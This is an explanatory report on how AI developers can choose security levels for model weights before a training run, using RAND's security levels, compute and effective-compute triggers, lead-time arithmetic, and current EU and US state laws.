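# Setting security requirements for AI model weights before a training run's results are known

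## What must be decided before a training run, and why is it uncertain?

A large artificial intelligence (AI) model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run and modify the model. Companies that train highly capable models therefore need to protect the weights against theft. They need to choose the level of protection well before the model exists, because stronger protections take months or years to put in place. But the level a model warrants depends largely on what it can do, which nobody knows with much confidence until training is over.

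### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

Weights are very large files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), puts the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, in the range of terabytes. They are stored mainly in data centers, which house the specialized chips for training and running models. In *Security*, a talk to researchers in the field, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers still kept weights on laptops too.

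A training run begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text over an enormous body of data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Next comes post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards answers or actions that succeed. Post-training turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, can add considerable skill, and usually includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Throughout the run, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not erase all the progress made so far.

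Each checkpoint is a complete set of weights that a thief can run as it stands or train further. Its value grows with the computing power already used, so a copy from the first days is worth little, while a copy from the end of pretraining holds the whole result of the longest stage. That later copy is in one respect more convenient for a thief than the finished model, because it has not yet had the refusal training that a thief would want to remove. Protection therefore has to be in place at or near the start of the run, rather than by the release date. RAND lists training first among the environments in which weights need protection, and its *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights while a developer is generating them as well as in storage.

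Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Reproducing the weights requires the data, algorithms and computing power that went into them, while a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

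The developer also cannot undo a theft. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on models whose developers publish the weights deliberately. Anyone who has the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behavior, and the safeguards on the provider's own service no longer cover every user. Anyone with a stolen copy is in the same position. RAND counted at least one known case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

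### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how strongly to protect weights uses the scale from the 2024 RAND report. It runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5), with each level defined by the attacker that a system can probably withstand. RAND gave each level a benchmark, a list of measures that experts judged to be about the minimum needed to reach it. The table gives one measure from each list.

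| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | One control from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, so that a stolen password alone does not open an account |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and never on staff members' own devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Authorized staff reach the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult |
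| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the system that stores the weights |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Outside production use, weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world |

The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2, but the steps between them vary in size. SL2's threat model excludes employees, although RAND regards insiders as one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upward, the defender must assume that some attackers already have unauthorized access, and the benchmark requires independent layers of security so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

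RAND's estimates for single methods of attack give some sense of how far apart the ends of the scale are. In the press release for the study, RAND (2024) gave an amateur a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the best-resourced states a more than 80 percent chance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the top as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

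RAND's scale has two limits as a basis for setting requirements. First, the experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that has implemented every SL4 measure may therefore have more or less than SL4 protection. Second, as RAND states, the levels match security measures to attackers but do not determine which level a model needs. That has to be decided separately, based on the model's capabilities.

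### Lead times

Lead time is the interval between deciding on a level of security and having it in place. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 methods of attack that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a catalog maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and designed them to be introduced step by step within six to twelve months. This is a fairly concrete planning figure for SL3, though a company's starting point will affect it. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, but she stressed that this was her own informal estimate.

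There is some reason to read the range with caution, because a measure that is feasible within a year will take longer if work on it doesn't start promptly. In 2024, RAND named seven priority measures, including fewer authorized staff, fewer copies of the weights, and programs against insider threats. It considered all seven feasible within a year, but none was in wide use at the time.

Above SL3, hardware begins to set the pace. At SL4, according to RAND, defenders can no longer trust software alone at the critical points and have to build the protection into hardware, which may change how they set up data centers. SL5 goes much further. The SL5 Standard, a preliminary draft dated March 2026 from a cross-industry group, deals only with requirements that organizations must plan years in advance, and Thiergart and colleagues put these under three main heads:

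- Buildings. Rooms that hold the weights need walls, floor and ceiling that form one unbroken barrier, with shielding against radio emissions that the builders should as far as possible include in the construction.
- Hardware. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before tapeout, the point at which the finished design goes to manufacture. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, whereas the standard wants the AI chip itself to control this.
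- Organizational capability. A developer needs a pipeline for vetting staff and a permanent monitoring program. Private vetting may turn out to be insufficient, in which case the developer would need help from government and possibly new legislation.

The group wants leading developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to do so. Developers would therefore need to complete years of preparation before they could activate SL5 that quickly.

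Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, gives estimates of similar magnitude in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. He proposes a national program of two to three years and puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centers in the tens of billions of dollars. He would first build small pilot sites, which could double as "emergency" facilities for models found after training to need the highest protection.

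In 2024 RAND held that SL5 was not yet achievable. By August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that builders could construct SL5 facilities with proven technology, but only for inference, which means running a model after its training. A secure inference site does not protect the checkpoints that a developer produced elsewhere in the preceding months. Training under SL5 also restricts the run itself. In the design of Thiergart and colleagues, systems with direct access to the weights sit in a closed enclave within one physical facility, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted storage devices. A run spread over several distant sites may be infeasible under those rules, so a developer that plans one may already have ruled out SL5 without noticing.

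### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer now at SL2 plans a training run that starts in month 12 and ends in month 16, counting today as month 0, and needs six to twelve months to reach SL3. If the developer decides on SL3 in month *d*, the upgrade takes *L* months and the run starts in month *s*, then the weights spend max(0, *d* + *L* − *s*) months under weaker protection than the developer decided on. To bring this to zero, the developer must decide by month *s* − *L*, which is month 6 if the upgrade takes six months and month 0, today, if it takes twelve.

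| Decision to move to SL3 | What the developer knows by then | SL3 in place (6-month lead time) | SL3 in place (12-month lead time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0, today | Planned computing power, results of earlier models | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Month 6 | Also the results of small trial runs | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| Month 12, run starts | Also the final design and the pretraining data | Month 18 | Month 24 |
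| Month 14, halfway | Also tests of an unfinished checkpoint | Month 20 | Month 26 |
| Month 16, run ends | Tests of the finished model can begin | Month 22 | Month 28 |

If a developer waits for the finished model before deciding to upgrade its security, the weights stay at SL2 until ten to sixteen months after the start of the run. Even deciding on the first day of training would be too late under either assumption, because SL3 would arrive two to eight months after the run ends.

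SL5 requires an earlier start. If activation takes six months, preparation has to be complete by month 6, and if preparation takes two to three years, it should have begun 18 to 30 months ago. A developer that had started in time could wait until month 6 to decide on activation, which is still six months before the first checkpoint.

The developer therefore has to decide now whether to begin the move to SL3, and whether to sign any contracts for buildings or chips that a later move to SL4 or SL5 would require. RAND advises organizations that must climb several levels in a few years to identify the slow measures from the higher levels and start them in parallel with the lower ones. The developer may also have to choose now between one training site and several, because that choice depends on where the chips will be. It can still postpone the run at any point, though delay has drawbacks.

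Before the run, the developer has a fair idea of how much computing power it will use, because it has ordered or rented the chips. It has also tested its own earlier models and can examine those that competitors have released. It does not know what improvements in method its researchers will find over the coming year, how much post-training will add, or what tools users will connect to the finished model. It also cannot know what rivals will have published by month 16, when a capability that is rare today may be freely available.

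A developer that has put half of its SL3 controls in place by month 12 cannot count on half the benefit. Each control adds some protection, but RAND points out that different kinds of attack are separate routes to the same weights, and that heavy investment against one kind does not make up for a gap elsewhere. An attacker could steal the weights from a single forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

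### The problem, and the methods that address it

The level of security a model needs depends on its capability, which the developer can measure properly only at the end of the training run. But the developer must choose that level before the run starts, early enough to put the security measures in place. Strengthening security later protects against future thefts but doesn't undo earlier ones. If it did, the developer could start with modest security and strengthen it once the test results came in. If the developer could put stronger security in place quickly, it could wait for results from a checkpoint, pause the run, and raise the level then.

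RAND mentions one way around the missing measurement, which is to apply strong security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which planned models count as potentially risky and what the default level should be, using only what can be observed in advance. Protecting everything at the highest level would avoid the guess, but the added burden also matters, and it would fall on far more than the one run because many controls cover a whole organization.

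Several methods try to provide a basis for setting security requirements before a run. The simplest uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a run (counted in FLOP), as a trigger. A trigger is a measurable condition that requires a new assessment or stronger protection once a model meets it. Effective compute adjusts the compute figure for better algorithms by multiplying it by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. A frontier-relative trigger is based on how the planned model compares with the best existing ones, so it moves as they improve. With capability thresholds, the developer names an ability in advance, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws unaided, and commits to a level of protection for any model that has it. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as compute grows, which allows researchers to forecast the result of a large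 run from a series of small ones. Tests during training replace part of the forecast with measurements on checkpoints, while the developer can still stop the run. A safety margin makes protection mandatory some distance before the point where the developer expects danger, to allow for error in the estimate.

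## Can the amount of computing power decide the level of security?

Training compute is the first firm number a developer has about a planned model, which is partly why the European Union and three American states have built AI laws around it. Compute works fairly well as a signal to start taking precautions, but it is a poor guide to how strong they should be, because models trained with the same compute can differ widely in what they can do.

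### Calculating compute before the run

The usual estimate needs only two figures from the design: the number of weights, or parameters (*N*), and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data (*D*). Training compute is then about 6 × *N* × *D*. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

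6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model planned to use 3.6 × 10^25 operations in training would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois use. It would fall under the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models and outside all three state laws.

A developer can check the figure against its hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the run above would take about 190,000 chip-weeks, or four months on about 11,000 chips. Real runs are slower than the rated speed, so the developer would need more chips or more time, but this error rarely changes whether a model is above or below a threshold.

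Unclear counting rules can change a run's compute figure. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights. If a tenth of the 400 billion parameters were active for any one token, the run would use about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay under the EU's threshold, though a thief would still get all 400 billion. Hooker (2024) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that policies at the time did not specify whether to count every expert or only the active ones, and she recommended counting them all.

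### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and should generally choose safeguards based on better measurements made later.

Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute at all are mostly practical. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model or its data. A developer that cuts compute while using the same algorithms gets a weaker model, but it may be able to lower the model's score on a particular test without losing much real ability. Training also costs more as compute rises. At a rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Most important for security, the developer can estimate compute before training and take precautions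 in advance, such as strong cybersecurity for compute-intensive runs, an example Heim and Koessler give.

The argument against going further is that compute is only indirectly related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and the uncertainty accumulates, so the paper calls compute a very crude proxy for risk. It concludes that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and less final the requirements attached to it should be. Crossing a compute threshold can reasonably oblige a developer to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, but the test results should then determine the safeguards. Similarly, under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess its risks, but the number of users does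 not determine what the platform must then change.

Heim and Koessler allow an exception for a few precautionary measures, including security. A developer may have to take these based on compute alone, provided it can drop them if the model turns out to be less capable than feared. This exception is sensible for weight security because the measures take a long time to put in place. But some are harder to reverse than others. A company can lift restrictions on staff access within days, but it cannot recover the money it spent on shielded rooms or specially designed hardware. The exception therefore suits cheaper, more reversible measures better than those at the top of RAND's scale.

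### Hooker's objections

Hooker, a computer scientist, called compute thresholds as governments had implemented them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker credits better data, training methods and design for much of the change.

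These comparisons are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. They sort models by parameter count, which is only one of the two factors in the compute estimate, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. They also compare newer models with older ones, so they mainly show that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. A developer comparing two of its own runs from the same year, with similar methods, can still expect the larger run to produce the more capable model.

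Hooker's objection to the specific thresholds is harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and Hooker argued that none could, because researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale. She also worried that a threshold set too high would have no practical effect. In 2024, no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold is expected to grow quickly. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. According to the paper, such growth could strain regulators and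 burden a growing number of developers. If a law had tied SL4 to 10^26, dozens of companies would soon have to give that level of protection to models well behind the best.

One of Hooker's arguments against rules based on compute is much weaker when the concern is theft. She points out that such rules treat two models trained with equal compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. That is a fair objection to a rule about releasing models, but a thief who has the weights can remove the safety training, so the two models need nearly the same protection.

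Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a moving one that targets the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry governments. This would probably sort finished models better, but it does little for a developer choosing security a year ahead, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler likewise argue that any initial filter has to use something measurable early.

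Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker more than the tone of the papers suggests. They accuse her of neglecting what thresholds are for, but they cite her when they call compute crude, and all three oppose letting compute alone determine the safeguards. They disagree about whether a crude filter is better than none. Using one is better when the decision has to be made before training.

### Ability that the count leaves out

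A computing-power threshold that catches harmless models wastes effort, but missing dangerous models is worse because it leaves their weights exposed to theft, which nobody can undo. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways a model could become dangerous while staying below the threshold: distillation, fine-tuning that takes little computing power, and heavy use of computing power after training.

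In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher." *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that uses less than 10^25 FLOP and is nearly as capable as a teacher above that threshold. The student would get less protection than its teacher if compute set the level of security, even though it has most of the teacher's ability and its smaller file is easier to smuggle out. The EU Act partly addresses this because its recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total, and regulators can classify a model on other grounds. A developer can avoid the problem by giving a student at least the same level of security as its teacher until tests show that it needs less.

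Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pretraining, leaving out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. It can improve a model's abilities far more than the extra compute suggests, so they would allow for that gain when setting the threshold. The EU and the three states also count later training. The 400-billion-parameter model would reach 10^26 FLOP only if post-training used another 6.4 × 10^25, nearly 1.8 times as much as pretraining. That would have been extraordinary in 2024, but developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. A company that extended this stage because it was going well could cross a legal threshold months after pretraining had ended. Companies should therefore estimate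 compute for the whole run, with a generous figure for reinforcement learning, and plan as though the model will cross any threshold within the estimated range.

None of these counts includes computing power used after training. A model may solve harder problems if it works through them at length or makes many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could let a model below a threshold perform as well as models above it, and so threatens the whole approach. The effect has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual inference compute may not be able to make good use of most of it. Adding inference to the count would make the total depend on how people use the model, which is up to the thief once the model is stolen. A state with large data centers could get more out of the same stolen file than a criminal group could, and the developer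 cannot know in advance how much inference compute a thief would use.

Specialized models can also be worrying at much smaller scales. According to Heim and Koessler, AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and they doubt that compute thresholds suit these tools. A 2023 US executive order, discussed below, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that amount, and Hooker saw no clear sign that it was more dangerous than its predecessors. She also noted that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data. The current state laws cover only models designed for general use, so they don't apply to a narrow biological model, however much compute it uses.

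### What the laws require

Four laws now use a compute threshold and include some duty to protect model weights. The revenue condition in the table refers to the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Status, October 2026 | Trigger | Duty to protect weights | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk"; other grounds are possible | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Once the model counts as posing systemic risk |
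| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, used or intended, and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | From the start of training, if the developer intends to pass the line |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California, described "in detail" | As in California, with a disclosure statement on file before development |
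| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California, with a yearly independent audit | Framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

The EU Act comes closest to a direct security requirement. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model crosses the compute threshold or is going to, so the duty can arise before the run starts. The developer may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and Heim and Koessler read this as permission to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The Act does not define "adequate" cybersecurity but leaves that to a code of practice, which developers may sign to show compliance. The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, calls for protection over the model's whole life cycle. Signatories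 must set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, based on their models' current and expected capabilities. Compute therefore brings a developer under the rules, and expected capability then guides which attackers it plans to stop.

California's law relies on public commitments. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws, shows that a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer or modification by anyone inside or outside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum security level or specify which attackers the company must defend against. A company could therefore commit only to SL2, as long as it published that commitment and met it. It could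 not lawfully make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

The law's wording handles timing better than most. It covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, so a company cannot claim to be exempt until its training run reaches 10^26 operations. From 2027, a state department must also review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. Because of the revenue condition, a young company with large investments but few sales could train a model well above 10^26 operations without being required to have a security framework.

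New York's rules follow California's closely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Of the three states' rules, this comes closest to a condition that a company must meet before training, but the statement has to identify only the company, its owners and its contacts, and need not mention security. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act was signed in December 2025, and the governor signed an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

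Illinois is the first of the three to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. An auditor could therefore discover that a promised security measure does not exist, but need not assess whether the promise was strong enough for the model. In the same version, the framework duty starts only in 2028, so it will not cover models that developers are training today unless they are still in use or unreleased by then.

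All three state laws require developers to report certain incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service's theft of weights may never trigger a report if it causes no visible harm, even though SL4 and SL5 exist to prevent such thefts.

### Two earlier attempts

The US federal government was the first to use the 10^26 threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report planned and ongoing training above that threshold, along with their physical and digital protections for the weights. It did not require any particular protection, but Heim and Koessler expected the reporting to put pressure on companies, since none would want to look careless to its regulator. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

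California's SB 1047 would have gone further and required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before they began training a covered model. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a model would be covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the cost condition would have been stricter. As computing became cheaper, a run would have had to be larger to meet it.

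Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Senator Wiener's office, Newsom then convened a group of experts whose work led to SB 53. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists what a company must disclose under SB 53, including the cybersecurity practices that protect its unreleased weights. SB 53 is considerably weaker on weight security than SB 1047 because it leaves the company to describe its own practices instead of setting a deadline for having protection in place.

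### Using a compute trigger in advance

A compute trigger helps only if it is based on the compute planned for the run. Suppose the developer in the earlier timeline, whose run lasts from month 12 to month 16, trains the 400-billion-parameter model and acts only when the running total passes 10^25. At a steady pace, this happens about five weeks into the run. If reaching SL3 then takes six to twelve months, the developer gets there three to nine months after the run has ended. If it instead acts on the estimate in month 0, it reaches SL3 by month 12, when the run starts.

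At that point the developer can begin the work it would need to defend against almost any serious attacker, such as finding every place where weights are stored and reducing the number of people who can copy them. It can also schedule a full assessment of the planned model and identify the hardware measures that a higher security level would require and that take a long time to put in place. These steps are worth taking even if the estimate turns out to be too high.

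Choosing between SL3 and SL4 requires information besides compute. Compute gives a rough idea of what a thief would save, which at the prices above is about $25 million for this run, not counting staff and experiments. That amount may indicate whether a criminal group or a competitor would find the theft worthwhile. An intelligence service is more likely to care about what the model can do. If one developer used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general assistant and another used the same amount to train a model that excels at finding unknown software flaws, the second developer would have far more reason to prepare for attack by a state.

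## How do triggers account for better algorithms and a moving frontier?

Triggers based on effective compute or on a comparison with the frontier stay current longer than triggers set at a fixed number of operations. But effective compute is hard to measure, and a trigger based on comparison with other models can lower protection just as models become more dangerous.

### Measuring effective compute

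Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations, and last year's methods would have needed 3 × 10^25 to match its performance. Relative to last year's methods, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined effective compute in its first safety policy as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in technique (Anthropic, 2023).

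To estimate the figure, a developer compares an old and a new training recipe, meaning the model's design, its data and the settings of the training software:

1. Train several models of different sizes with the old recipe and record the loss of each, which is its average error in predicting the next token of a fixed test text.
2. Fit a curve to the results, usually *L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α). Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes. The fit supplies *A* and α.
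3. Train a model with the new recipe and measure its loss on the same text.
4. Solve the old curve for the compute that would have given that loss: *C* = (*A* / (*L* − *E*))^(1/α).

The efficiency multiplier is the new model's effective compute divided by the compute actually used. Before a large run, the developer can measure this multiplier on small trial models and apply it to the planned number of operations.

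The result is sensitive to α. Suppose the new recipe cuts the removable part of the loss, *L* − *E*, by 10 percent at equal compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an α of 0.093, measured on small models. At that value, the cut is equivalent to using 3.1 times the compute. The paper also cites an earlier study that found an α of 0.154 with different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens, which would make the same cut equivalent to only 2.0 times the compute. A company that promises to reassess its models at every 4× increase in effective compute should therefore fix the test text and the curve in advance. Otherwise, it may be unclear whether a new model has reached the threshold.

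The choice of test also matters, because a new recipe rarely improves every skill equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on single tests with what their general ability predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. A multiplier measured on general text could likewise miss a large gain in programming, which is closer to what an attacker would want. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of data, such as coding and science, related to the dangers it was tracking. It called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric.

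### Why the multiplier can change with scale

The calculation is simplest when the old and new curves have the same α, because the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has a larger α, the multiplier grows with compute, roughly in proportion to *C*^(α_new/α_old − 1). A recipe that saves little compute in a small trial may then save a lot in the full run.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, a type of network common before 2017. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times as much. They extrapolated a factor of about 77 at the compute of leading models in 2017. They estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and that 88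 percent of that gain, measured logarithmically, came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more at larger scale.

The choice of reference recipe can also change the apparent rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. A developer should use its own most recent fully tested model as the reference, since a comparison with an older one may include gains that come from scale alone.

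Multiplying the small-scale gains from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have made training 21.7 times more efficient than the LSTM baseline if their effects had multiplied, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. However, small-scale results can also understate the gain in a large run if the improvements' effects grow with scale.

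This evidence is limited for a company planning a run today, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations. A Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same slope as a modern one, so a constant multiplier may be a fair approximation for two Transformer recipes a year apart. But the study only covers innovations up to 2023, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. A developer can measure the multiplier in trial models of several sizes as a precaution, which takes relatively little compute. If the multiplier rises with size, the developer should expect a larger value in the full run.

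### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ. A 2024 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.83 a year between 2012 and 2023, and Anthropic used 2.8 in its 2024 policy. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the gains over the same years and got a factor of about 2.1 a year.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. They first placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then assumed that a model's capability equals *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within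 each generation shared a recipe and differed mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

That number depends heavily on which generation of Llama models *k* comes from. It is 5× a year with the original Llama models, 4× with Llama 2 and 20× with Llama 3.1. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

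The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in December 2025, about 60× a year. This figure describes how quickly later developers can match a capability that already exists. They can copy published methods and train on the outputs of leading models, neither of which helps a company trying to surpass the best existing model. The 60× rate is therefore too high for forecasting progress at the frontier, but it is relevant to how long stolen weights stay valuable. At that rate, matching the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example would take only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, so a capable rival would soon have less reason to steal it.

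These rates determine how often a trigger based on effective compute fires. If a developer's training compute grows by a factor *g* each year and its algorithms improve by a factor *a*, effective compute quadruples every 12 × ln(4) / ln(*g* × *a*) months. The table uses compute growth of 5× a year, somewhat faster than the 4.1× that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Months to a 4× increase | Months to a 6× increase |
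|---|---|---|---|
| None | Compute growth alone | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 3× | The 2024 study's 2.83×, rounded up | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 60× | MIRI's estimate for catching up | 2.9 | 3.8 |

If algorithms improve at Ho and colleagues' central rate, a developer that makes no allowance for this would reassess about half as often as it should. The difference between 3× and 6× matters much less, since it moves the next assessment by only five weeks.

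Moving to SL3 takes six to twelve months, so a developer that starts only when a 4× effective-compute trigger fires will pass one or two more such triggers before the protection is ready. A single run can also pass the trigger very early. If the predecessor of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model used a fifth of the compute a year earlier, and algorithms improved 3× to 6× a year, the new model's effective compute would be 15 to 30 times its predecessor's. At a steady pace, the run would pass 4× within two to five weeks. The developer can avoid the delay by calculating effective compute from its plan in month 0, as it can with a plain compute trigger.

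### The reassessment intervals companies have used

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing models for dangerous capabilities after every 4× increase in effective compute, even mid-run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model can pass a danger point between tests, and frequent testing limits how far past it the model can go. Anthropic therefore made the 4× interval smaller than its safety buffer, which was 6× at the time.

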